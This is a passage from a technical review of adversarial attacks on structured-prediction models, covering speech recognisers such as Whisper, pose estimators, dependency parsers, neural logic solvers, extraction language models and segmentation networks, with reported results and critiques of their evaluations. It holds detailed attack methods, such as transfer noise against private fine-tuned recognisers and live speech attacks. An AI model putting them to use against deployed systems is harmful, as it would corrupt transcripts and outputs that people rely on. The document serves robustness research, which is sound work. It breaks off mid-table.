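Suppose someone says "turn left at the light" and the attacker picks the rival transcript "turn left at night". The rival drops one word and replaces another, so its WER is 2/5 = 0.4. If the true transcript leads by d = 0.5, the Gaussian number exceeds the gap with probability 0.31, and H = 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.12. Raising the rival's score increases H at a rate of 0.40 × 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.14. If raising an input value by one unit adds 3 to the rival's score and subtracts 1 from the true transcript's, H rises at a rate of 0.14 × 4 = 0.56, so the attacker raises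 that value. Once the rival leads by 0.5, H is 0.69 × 0.4 = 0.28. The recogniser now outputs the rival, unless a third transcript scores higher.

In the gradient formula, the task loss only scales the gradient, and attacks commonly keep only the gradient's direction or signs. With a single fixed rival, the task loss therefore has no effect on such an attack, which just closes the gap between two scores. The task loss can affect the direction when the attacker sums many terms, such as one for each joint, or uses the loss to choose the rival.

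### Speech experiments

Cisse and colleagues attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. Without an attack, its WER was 12%. ε limited how much any single input value could change.

| ε | WER, attack on the CTC loss | WER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51.0% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68.0% | 96.1% |

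Houdini did much better at every limit, but the word error rate may not be the reason. The rival was always "forty two", so ℓ was constant for each recording and scaled the gradient without changing its signs. If the steps used only those signs, as is standard under this kind of limit, the advantage came from pushing the recogniser towards a specific wrong output.

The absolute figures are also odd. At ε = 0.05, Houdini had a character error rate of 4.5%, or roughly 25 wrong characters per 100 words, but a WER of 46%, or 46 word errors per 100 words. One wrong character can cause two word errors only by adding or removing a space, so nearly all the errors would have to be misplaced spaces, which doesn't match the published sample transcripts.

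In a listening test, about 100 people heard an original recording and its altered version and had to match a third clip to one of them. They were right 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the NIPS reviews of *Houdini* (2017), a referee who listened to the audio files reported a buzzing sound and suspected it came from converting spectrograms back to audio. The test would not reveal a buzz present in both versions.

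Cisse and colleagues also played altered clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose model they couldn't inspect. They had computed the changes on their own recogniser. For a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated", Google Voice transcribed the original as "The bearing was graceful an animated" and the altered clip as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The researchers published two such examples but no error rate, so it remained unknown how often the changes also worked on Google Voice.

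Houdini was less successful at forcing a particular transcript. The recogniser's output moved towards the chosen phrase only if that phrase sounded similar to the original. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later produced every target transcript they tried by minimising the CTC loss for the target phrase. They tested ten random phrases for each of 100 recordings on a different recogniser, DeepSpeech, using up to 5,000 gradient steps per recording. The average peak of the added noise was about 3% of the recording's peak.

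Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss to ignore any character that already has the highest probability. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still rewards making the "A" more certain. The new loss cut the noise to about 1.3% of the recording's peak, but these quieter examples were reliable only against greedy decoding, which takes the most probable character in each frame.

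### Pose experiments

For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues attacked an Hourglass network on 3,000 images. For each joint, the rival was the highest-scoring position more than half a head's size away. After 100 steps, Houdini had cut the share of correctly placed joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, compared with 24.12% for an attack on the squared error.

Houdini also needed smaller changes. To bring the share down to 50%, it changed the pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.0037, compared with 0.0048 for the squared error. By the end of the attack, the average was 0.0048 for Houdini and 0.0093 for the squared error. The difference was much smaller when the attacker wanted the network to output a particular pose, with final averages of 0.0079 for Houdini and 0.0089 for the squared error.

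In segmentation, attacks using Houdini halved the mean intersection over union (mIoU) with a change to the image about 30% smaller than attacks using the training loss needed, though researchers have since designed losses specifically for pixel labelling.

These models are outdated. On the test set where the 2017 recogniser had a word error rate of 12%, wav2vec 2.0, a widely used successor, has about 2%. The old error rates under attack are therefore weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

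### How vulnerable current recognisers are

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) showed that keeping the fine-tuned model private gives little protection. They computed noise on the public model, without querying the private one. The noise had at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy. Across four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), it raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%.

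Errors can spread through a structured output such as a Whisper transcript, because Whisper writes it piece by piece and each piece depends on the ones before. Under attack, Whisper may repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and thanks for watching. Recognisers trained with CTC make errors that are more local, such as breaking a word into fragments.

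Ordinary adversarial training cut the average WER under this attack to 42.8%, and the new defence, TransferBreaker, cut it to 27.8%. TransferBreaker trains partly on noise computed on the public model and partly on noise computed from the gradients of the public and private models together. It also keeps the network's internal representation of attacked audio close to the public model's representation of the clean audio. Its WER on clean audio was 18.9%, 2.5 points higher than without a defence.

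Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence. Such an attacker can train a stand-in model with the same procedure and use it to compute the noise. The table shows the WER of Whisper-medium with TransferBreaker.

| What the attacker has | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| The defence procedure and other speech data | 44.1% | 44.7% |
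| The defence procedure and the private training data | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% | 58.3% |

Much of the protection depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Against an attacker with full access, TransferBreaker was no better than ordinary adversarial training, and the recogniser's word error rate was above 50%. Two methods that clean the audio before recognition did worse even against the simplest attack, with word error rates between 52% and 64%.

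Adversarial training can also fail when the attacker makes a different kind of change. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one network to turn speech into features that describe its sounds, shifted these features by up to 10% of their total size, and turned them back into audio with another network. They computed all their attacks on the undefended Whisper-small.

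| Attack | No defence | Four kinds of adversarial training | Four ways of processing the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack on the waveform | 61% | 8–10% | 8–46% |
| Shifted features | 75% | 67–71% | 57–79% |

The low figures in the first row don't show that the defences work against waveform attacks, because none of the attacks used the defended models' gradients. The second row is stronger evidence, since the defences failed against an attack that wasn't tailored to any of them. The same audio gave a WER of 53% on Whisper-large and 40–42% on two CTC recognisers. Ten volunteers transcribed it with a WER of 5.5%. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings.

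Some attacks on Whisper target only the marker that ends the transcript. A short universal sound clip can make Whisper produce this marker too early. Liao and colleagues measured a word error rate (WER) of 99.5% for such an attack, but only 7.5% after a filter removed the high frequencies. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) also found this filter promising against attacks that suppress part of a transcript. But shifted features still caused a WER of 68% after filtering.

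Attacks on live speech are harder because the attacker must add noise before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict the next words from those already spoken. A second network then generated three seconds of noise from the prediction and the audio so far. The whole process took 0.6 seconds on average. With noise at 1/100 of the speech's energy, the strongest version raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 36%, about three times the WER under the best earlier live attack. Training the noise generator required access to the recogniser's gradients.

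### Pose estimation since Houdini

Attacks on pose estimation have been studied far less. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation* (2026) tests both heatmap models and newer ones that find people and joints in a single pass. The attack needs no gradients. It tries several small, equal-sized changes to a video frame and measures how far each one moves the predicted joints from where the model places them in the clean frame. In *LatentStealth*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) attacked models that also estimate body shape and facial expression. They observed that developers of these models have focused on accuracy and paid little attention to security.

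### Whether attackers still need the task loss

Speech researchers have mostly gone back to using the training loss. The attacks by Nafez, Liao and Xie and their colleagues all increase it, and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses the same approach. Xie and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the highest possible WER but train their generator on the CTC loss. The training loss is good enough for attacking undefended recognisers, because when it already produces a WER of 93%, a better loss would add little evidence that the model is vulnerable.

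The choice matters more for defended models, because a weak attack makes a defence look strong. Nafez and colleagues tested one attack that uses the WER directly, a gradient-free random search, which they combined with a gradient attack on the training loss. Against TransferBreaker, the combination caused fewer errors than their main training-loss attack in all six tests, for example 22.7% compared with 24.2% for Whisper-medium in Polish. But random search is inefficient on a recording with thousands of samples per second, so this result reflects the search method more than the choice of loss.

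Standard attacks on the training loss may sometimes fall well short of the worst case. Xie and colleagues' generator, which must predict the coming words, did more damage in its zero-delay tests than a gradient attack with access to the whole recording. An attacker with the whole recording could in principle find the same noise, so the gradient attack must have missed it.

The best evidence for attacking the task's own error measure comes from pose estimation, although the large difference found in 2017 came from an obsolete network. The 2026 black-box attack shows that an attacker who only compares outputs can use such a measure without any surrogate. An attacker who follows gradients can also use it with little extra computation, by calculating the true error after each step and keeping the result with the highest error, as Nafez and colleagues did in one of their comparison attacks. Testing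 a defended speech recogniser with a white-box attack that also pushes it towards specific wrong transcripts, as Houdini does, would better show how much of its measured robustness is real.

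## Parsers, taggers and learned solvers: when changing the input changes the right answer

Attacks on speech recognisers can keep the original transcript as the correct answer, but a small edit to a sentence can change its correct parse, just as deleting a letter from "They fish" changed its correct tags. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "I am a writer". In the usual scheme for English, "writer" is the main word and the other three depend on it. If an attacker replaces "am" with "fire", then "fire" becomes the main word and "writer" its object, so three of the four words attach differently. If the attacker still used the old tree as the answer key, a correct parse of the new sentence would be marked as having three errors.

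A standard gradient attack also depends on knowing the correct tree. It shifts the word vectors in the direction that makes that tree less probable, then replaces the words with those whose vectors are nearest. It can't take a second step without the correct tree for the new sentence, which nobody has worked out. The new sentence may not even be grammatical. In the paper's example, the first step produces "I fires a writer".

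### Two reference parsers in place of an answer key

Han and colleagues estimated the missing answer with two other parsers. If parsers B and C build the same tree for an altered sentence, that tree is probably right, and if the victim, parser A, builds a different one, A is probably wrong. The attack score is

s_p = f(B, C) − f(A, B) − f(A, C),

where f compares the trees of two parsers. The paper describes f as measuring the difference between trees, but the formula rewards the intended outcome only if f measures their similarity, for example the share of words to which both parsers give the same head.

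For example, all three parsers might agree on every word of a ten-word sentence before the attack, so s_p = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If B and C agree on nine words after the attack, while A agrees with B on six and with C on five, the score rises to 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2. The highest possible score is 1, when B and C agree on every word and A agrees with neither on any word.

The formula has a weakness in that it also rewards sentences with no clear parse. If the three parsers produce three completely different trees for a garbled sentence, every term is zero and so is s_p. That is a better score for the attacker than the −0.2 from a sentence on which A is probably wrong about four words out of ten.

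Two other terms in the reward are meant to keep the sentences sensible:

reward = α·s_p − β·perplexity + γ·BERTScore.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2. Ordinary prose has lower perplexity. BERTScore measures how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original. For parsing, the weights α, β and γ were 1, 0.001 and 100. If f is a share between 0 and 1, a fall of 0.01 in BERTScore cancels a gain of 1 in s_p.

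A neural network that rewrites whole sentences learned to maximise this reward by reinforcement learning, which made its high-reward rewrites more likely. It had first learned to restore sentences with some words masked out, so it started close to copying its input. The attacker needs only the victim's outputs during training, and afterwards the network can rewrite new sentences without querying the victim.

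### The gap between automatic and human scores

The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences parsed by hand. The victim was the Deep Biaffine parser, and the references were two parsers of other designs. In the table, an attack on a sentence succeeds if the victim attaches at least one word to the wrong head. The last two rows show a later rescoring of the same generator.

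| | Unaltered sentences | Word replacement | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 156 | 217 | 174 |
| Fluency, human rating from 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 3.21 | 3.84 |
| Sentences with an error, automatic | 40.7% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| Sentences with an error, human | – | 64% | 72% |
| Wrong words, automatic | 4.6% | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| Wrong words, human | – | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| Sentences with an error, rescored | 21.0% | – | 53.8% |
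| Wrong words, rescored | 1.7% | – | 5.6% |

The generator beat one-step word replacement by 21.6 percentage points under automatic scoring, but by only 8 points according to human annotators, who checked 50 of its sentences. If they also checked 50 baseline sentences, the 8-point lead amounts to four sentences and could easily be chance. The difference in wrong words is more convincing.

The rescoring in *SHARP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, explains much of the gap. *SHARP* reports that the original calculation counted every word on which the three parsers did not all agree as a success for the attacker. This included words on which B and C disagreed, for which the method had no reference answer. *SHARP* instead counted only words on which B and C agreed, and checked how often A differed.

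The old and new scores together imply that the two references disagreed on about 3% of words in the original sentences and about 20% in the generated ones. Most of the 24.1% was disagreement between the references. The generator apparently exploited the weakness in its reward by producing many sentences that were hard for every parser.

The human figure, 72%, lies between the two automatic ones because annotators could also judge words on which the reference parsers disagreed. The rescored figure leaves those words out, and the victim parser probably makes many of its errors on them. But the annotators saw the reference parsers' trees while they worked, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

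The choice of references matters too. Human annotators found errors on 11.4% of words when all three parsers had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, compared with 18.3% when the parsers had three different designs. Parsers of one design tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing them doesn't reveal those mistakes.

### Tagging, and training on the generated sentences

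Han and colleagues also attacked a part-of-speech tagger, using two other taggers as references. Automatic scoring again favoured the generator, which succeeded on 89.0% of sentences, against 71.6% for word replacement. Human annotators found errors in 52% of sentences for the generator and 16% for word replacement, and in 8.1% and 1.8% of words respectively. The generator's rescored rate is only 23.2% of sentences. The human results clearly favour the generator on this task, although neither method comes near its first automatic score. In one successful attack, the tagger labelled "The" in "The market went" as a proper noun.

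To test a defence, they added 2,000 generated sentences to the parser's training data, using the tree on which B and C agreed as the correct answer. This raised the share of words that the parser attached correctly on ordinary test sentences from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding ordinary newspaper sentences on which B and C agreed raised it to 95.51%, so a little under half of the gain may come from extra data of any kind. For the tagger, adding 1,000 generated sentences raised accuracy from 97.55% to 97.68%.

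The evidence that this training made the parser harder to attack is weak. Under attack, the share of wrong words fell from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence in a sample of 50. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁹ for these changes, which a sample that small can't support.

### Searching for a sentence instead of training a generator

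SHARP replaces the generator with a search that starts afresh from each sentence. It tries to maximise

F = r × BERTScore / perplexity, with r = f(B, C) + [1 − f(A, B)] + [1 − f(A, C)].

The factor r is s_p plus 2, so the ten-word example has r = 1.8. With a BERTScore of 0.9 and a perplexity of 150, F is 0.0108. If another edit raises r to 2.4 but doubles the perplexity, F falls to 0.0072 and the search ranks the first sentence higher. Because the terms multiply, the other terms offset a badly garbled sentence's perplexity less easily than they did in the earlier sum.

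Each step replaces, inserts or deletes one word, with new words drawn from the 50 that a language model rates most likely to fit the position. Early in the search, most steps make a random edit and sometimes accept one that lowers F, which helps the search escape dead ends. Later steps are greedy, trying several words and keeping the best two sentences. In a trial on 300 sentences, this mixture changed the parse of 32.8% of words, compared with 31.7% for greedy steps alone and 10.0% for random steps alone.

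Zhang and colleagues compared SHARP with the generator and with an earlier attack that replaces words only with others of the same part of speech. The earlier attack comes from *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2020). The comparison used the full test set, and the automatic scores below use the corrected calculation.

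| | Same part of speech | Generator | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error, automatic | 30.2% | 53.8% | 100.0% |
| Wrong words, automatic | 2.8% | 5.6% | 32.4% |
| Sentences with an error, human | 42% | 70% | 93% |
| Wrong words, human | 15.3% | 23.8% | 38.4% |
| Fluency, human rating | 4.57 | 4.07 | 4.21 |
| Same meaning, human rating | 4.07 | 3.16 | 3.65 |

The perfect automatic score is weak evidence because the search maximises almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures. SHARP is also well ahead in the human evaluation, which is better evidence. But the comparison is unequal, because the attack by Zheng and colleagues could change at most 15% of the words, while SHARP could make 50 edits to a sentence, so only the BERTScore term kept SHARP's sentences close to the originals.

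SHARP also led on tagging. Human judges found tagging errors in 89% of its sentences, compared with 52% of the generator's. The share of wrongly tagged words differed much less, at 10.4% for SHARP and 8.1% for the generator.

Some of the errors are easy to check without a reference parser. When "What is Santa Fe worth?" became "What is Santa actually worth?", the attacked parser attached "Santa" to "actually". Zhang and colleagues suspected that questions with unusual words were rare in the training data, so they filled the template "What does [name] [surname] like?" with 100 random names. The parser made a mistake in every one. It also parsed "It is widely expected that they will." correctly, but failed when they removed the full stop. A person can verify the right tree for a template once and then test hundreds of sentences against it, so these failures are stronger evidence than the average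 success rates.

Retraining on about 8,000 SHARP sentences raised the parser's ordinary accuracy from 95.37% to 95.53%. In a new attack on 300 sentences, the share of words it parsed wrongly fell from 32.8% to 28.0%, so most of the vulnerability remained. Retraining on sentences from a search that ignored the meaning term lowered ordinary accuracy to 94.57%.

### Edits that are supposed to leave the parse alone

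The attack by Zheng and colleagues replaces words only with others of the same part of speech, so the original tree should still be correct and there is no need to estimate a new one. It leaves pronouns, articles, conjunctions and punctuation unchanged because they have few harmless substitutes.

In the white-box version, the attacker adds up the parser's margins,

F(x) = Σ over words of max[ score of the correct head − highest score of a wrong head, −ε ],

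and computes how strongly F depends on each word's vector. The cut-off at −ε stops the attack from spending effort on words that the parser already gets clearly wrong. The attack changes the most influential words first. From the substitutes that a language model suggests, it picks the one whose vector lies closest to where the gradient would move the original.

When allowed to change at most 15% of the words, this attack caused new errors in 77% of sentences. It replaced 2.4 words per sentence on average, and the share of correctly attached words fell from 95.5% to 80.4%. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against parsers that also received part-of-speech tags (69%) or built their word vectors from characters (64%). The black-box version succeeded on 51% of sentences for the word-based parser.

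Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can change the correct tree. In "She ate pizza with anchovies", the phrase "with anchovies" attaches to "pizza". If "anchovies" is replaced with "friends", another plural noun, the phrase attaches to "ate". Three parsing specialists judged 100 white-box and 100 black-box sentences, and by majority vote found that 80% of the white-box sentences and 75% of the black-box ones had kept their structure. If the 80% rate also holds among successful attacks, the share of sentences with an adversarial version that keeps the original structure falls from 77% to about 62%.

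According to Zhang and colleagues, small edits change the correct parse about 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the correct label in a sentiment classification task. But they used different attacks for the two tasks. For the parser, they used the gradient attack that turns "am" into "fires", which isn't designed to preserve grammar. How often the right answer changes depends heavily on the kind of edit as well as on the task.

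Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, made the edits stricter still. They gathered substitutes from a language model, word vectors and two dictionaries, then applied four filters. The success rate fell with each one:

| Filters in use | Successful attacks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% | 326 |
| + similar word vector | 75% | 287 |
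| + grammar checker | 71% | 255 |
| + limit on the rise in perplexity | 44% | 140 |

Annotators found the structure unchanged in 85% of the final sentences, and judged them more fluent than those of Zheng and colleagues in 80 of 100 cases. The apparent vulnerability had fallen by half, although the filters remove valid attacks that use a rare word as well as invalid sentences.

Some of the attack's success came from words the parser had not seen in training. When Wang, Che and colleagues allowed only substitutes that occurred in the training data, the success rate against a parser with fixed word vectors fell from 55% to 46%. The rate was also 46% when the parser used vectors from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, even though the attacker could use unfamiliar words.

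Changing words in one phrase can also cause parsing errors in another. Zheng and colleagues picked two phrases of 4 to 12 words in the same sentence, changed up to three words in one, and counted only errors inside the other. With at least one word between the phrases, the white-box attack succeeded in 29% of the sentences that had a suitable pair. Here the substitutes could be any words, because a parser should handle one phrase correctly even if someone has garbled another. This resembles the way edits to web pages can cause errors on an unedited page through its links, but the parser has no explicit link terms between distant words.

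Training on altered sentences worked better here than it had for the generator. Wang, Che and colleagues altered the whole training set and retrained the RoBERTa parser on both the original and altered sentences. The attack's success rate fell from 46% to 30%, while the share of correctly attached words on clean text fell only from 97.09% to 97.03%. But the training sentences have to match the attack. Under the white-box attack, Zheng and colleagues' word-based parser attached 80.4% of words correctly before retraining, 80.8% after training on black-box examples and 88.9% after training on white-box ones.

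Combining parsers gave a smaller benefit. Attacks often depend on quirks of one model. Sentences that fooled the RoBERTa parser 46% of the time fooled a copy with different random starting values 40% of the time, and parsers with other word vectors only 26% to 30% of the time. Averaging the predictions of four parsers with different vectors lowered the success rate to 42%, and this defense doesn't require guessing the attacker's method in advance.

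### Logic and route problems with a known new answer

For some structured problems, an attacker can change the input and still be certain of the correct output. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) call such changes "sound". They studied neural networks that learn to solve logic puzzles and plan routes. Conventional programs can also do these tasks, but they can take a very long time on large cases.

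A satisfiability problem asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, for example

(a or b or not c) and (a or c).

Each clause needs at least one true literal, meaning a variable or its negation. Making a and c true and b false satisfies both clauses. An attacker who has this solution may add or delete any literals, provided that every clause keeps at least one that the solution makes true. One permitted result is

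(a or not c) and (c).

The old solution still works, so the correct answer is still "satisfiable". But only two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the new formula, down from five, so a solver has fewer solutions to find. For an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker can delete literals, which only makes the clauses harder to satisfy, or add or change clauses as long as some contradictory group of clauses stays intact.

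Route planning allows a similar construction. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Suppose the attacker knows the best route and adds a place Z. Inserting Z between two places A and B costs a detour of

distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B).

If the smallest detour over all pairs belongs to two places P and Q that are already neighbours on the best route, the new best route visits Z between them, and the attacker can work this out without a solver. Removing Z from any new route leaves a route through the old places, which can't be shorter than the old best one, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour. For example, the best route through the four corners of a square with sides of 10 km is 40 km. If a place is added 1 km outside the middle of one side, the detour between the two nearest corners is 0.2 km and every other detour is at least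 3 km, so the new best route is 40.2 km.

Geisler and colleagues used the logic construction to attack NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Their attack lets each literal be partly present, follows the gradient, and then samples whole edits from the fractional ones. NeuroSAT was right on 89% of unaltered formulas with 10 to 40 variables. After the attack changed 5% of the literals, NeuroSAT recognised fewer than 20% of the satisfiable formulas. Changing 0.2% of the literals brought that share below half, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

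Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deletions fooled the network in about 30% of cases. Accuracy across both kinds of formula fell to 50%, so the paper's claim that the attack fools NeuroSAT on the overwhelming majority of formulas holds only for the satisfiable ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that NeuroSAT seems to answer "satisfiable" only after it has found a solution, and an attacker can hide the solutions of a satisfiable formula but can't create one for an unsatisfiable formula.

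Because the labels are exact, training on these formulas can't teach the network anything false, and a perfect solver would be both accurate and robust. In practice, further training on altered formulas recovered little:

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Altered formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
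| 50–100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |

The attack had lowered accuracy by 39 points on the smaller formulas, and training recovered four of those points. During this training, Geisler and colleagues had to limit the attack to 1% of the literals in satisfiable formulas, because stronger changes harmed the network. They took this as a sign that the network isn't expressive enough. Accuracy improved on most other collections of formulas, but fell from 66.1% to 63.7% on one public benchmark.

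The route planners were fragile too. One network judges whether a route within a given length exists, and adding five places fooled it in most cases where such a route did exist. A second network, which predicts the route itself, produced routes more than 2% longer than the best. For comparison, a simple traditional rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest remaining place produces routes about 2.3% longer than the best on ordinary problems.

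### Language models that extract information

Information extraction turns text into records of the people, places, relations and events it mentions. *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of language models on this task with 14 kinds of altered text. GPT-4 wrote most of the changes under instructions that determined the new correct answer. For example, it replaced "University of Ferrara" with "University of Salamanca", so the correct output is still an organisation but has a different name. Other changes extended the sentence, introduced typing errors or removed capital letters. People checked the altered texts and discarded any with mistakes.

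The scores below are F-scores out of 100. KnowCoder is a seven-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained for extraction, both with and without altered text. DeepSeek-R1 received only ten examples in its prompt.

| Task and model | Unaltered | Names or event words replaced | No capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities: KnowCoder | 84.4 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| Entities: KnowCoder, altered text in training | 86.1 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
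| Entities: DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 57.2 |
| Relations: KnowCoder | 81.4 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| Relations: KnowCoder, altered text in training | 82.2 | 66.5 | 81.3 |
| Relations: DeepSeek-R1 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 20.6 |
| Events: KnowCoder | 68.2 | 54.6 | 66.1 |
| Events: KnowCoder, altered text in training | 69.1 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
| Events: DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 41.8 | 45.7 |

Like the older parsers, the newer models struggled with unfamiliar words. In most comparisons, replacing names or event words did the most damage to KnowCoder, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that models memorise particular names instead of using the context. DeepSeek-R1 lost fewer points when names changed, but its original score was much lower. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

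The tests are also milder than an attack, because nobody chose the changes to fool a particular model. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, searched for the worst substitute in each sentence. A similar search over the kinds of changes used in these tests would presumably find larger drops.

Retraining worked about as well as it had for the parser with RoBERTa vectors, and it needed little data. Zhu and colleagues computed the model's loss on a large pool of altered texts, trained on the 10% with the highest loss, then repeated this with another 5%. This is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, because the adversary picks from a fixed list instead of searching. The retrained model did as well as one trained on the whole pool. It did better on text from other collections, with an average score of 60.6 against 55.6, perhaps because the model trained on the whole pool had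 overfitted.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a simple calculation can recover parse trees from a language model's internal vectors. The calculation was less accurate when a word was far from its head or deep in the tree, but unexpected words made little difference. An attacker might therefore gain more from lengthening a sentence than from inserting odd words. However, the study didn't test any attacks, and recovering a tree from internal vectors isn't the same as asking a model to parse.

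When a system's output leads to a database lookup, researchers can run the query, instead of using a reference parser, to check whether a changed input still has the same right answer. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A language model rewrites each question, for instance by replacing the phrase for a relation with a synonym, and the researchers run the formal query to confirm that it still returns the same answer. About 94% of the rewrites passed this check. Swapping the person or place in the question changes the correct answer, so the study excludes those swaps from its attack results and uses them only for diagnosis. The same kind of check suits text-to-SQL models, which turn questions into database queries. Attackers have also targeted these models by poisoning their training data.

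## Image segmentation: stronger attacks and the defences that survived them

A slightly altered photograph, unlike an edited sentence, almost always keeps its correct labels, so the attacker can judge the model's predictions against the original labels. Attacking a segmentation model is difficult because a single small alteration of the image has to change 100,000 or more decisions, one for each pixel, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to change only one.

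Early attacks on segmentation models were weak, which made the models look more robust than they were. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the mistaken belief that these models are inherently more robust than classifiers goes back to a 2018 study by Arnab, Miksik and Torr. The early work borrowed the standard attack on classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises a loss, cuts back any change that exceeds a limit called the radius, and repeats. A radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The early attacks used the training loss, which is the cross-entropy −log p summed over all pixels, where p is the probability that the model gives to a pixel's true class.

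### Why cross-entropy misdirects the attack

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising it on pixels that are already wrong, just as an attack on speech can raise the training loss without causing a new word error. The gradient steers PGD towards exactly these pixels. A network gives each pixel a score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class k is pₖ for a wrong class and p − 1 for the true class. The squared length of the pixel's gradient is therefore

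(1 − p)² + Σ over wrong classes of pₖ².

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares have the smallest sum when all K − 1 of them are equal, and that sum can't exceed 1 − p. This gives the bounds in the work that did most to correct the picture, by Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*:

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ squared gradient ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p).

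Both bounds grow as p falls. With 21 classes, a pixel whose true class has probability 0.01 has a squared gradient of at least 1.03, while a pixel at 0.9 has at most 0.11. The second figure can be tightened to 0.02, because the squared probabilities of the wrong classes can't add up to more than (1 − p)². The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore at least seven times as large for the thoroughly fooled pixel as for the one that is still confidently correct. PGD adds up the gradients of all pixels, so as it fools more of them, a larger share of the sum comes from pixels that need no further change.

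### Shifting the effort to pixels that are still correct

All the remedies multiply each pixel's cross-entropy, or its gradient, by a weight that is small for pixels the attack has already fooled.

SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the pixel weights as the attack proceeds. At step t of T, misclassified pixels get the weight λ = (t − 1)/(2T) and correct pixels get 1 − λ. The first step therefore ignores misclassified pixels, and by the last step both groups count almost equally. Misclassified pixels need some weight because later changes to the image might make them correct again. But these weights offset the bias for only about the first quarter of the steps, after which the pixel at 0.01 again affects the update more than the pixel at 0.9.

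CosPGD, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, gives each pixel a weight that varies smoothly with the model's output. It maps each class score to a value between 0 and 1, then divides the true class's value by the length of the vector of all values. A pixel with values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for three classes gets a weight of 0.97 if the second class is the true one and 0.11 if the first is.

Croce and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label and never exceeds log 2. Their derivation implies that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ p log(1 + 1/p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This factor goes to zero as p does. They also tried a masked cross-entropy, which leaves misclassified pixels out of the loss. Because a pixel is left out as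 soon as it is misclassified, the next attack step may make it correct again.

Matyasko and colleagues used the Tsallis cross-entropy, a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q:

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^(1−q), so for q = 0 the weight is just p. The table shows the range of the squared gradient under each loss, again with 21 classes. (CosPGD is missing because its weight depends on the individual class scores.)

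| Loss | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
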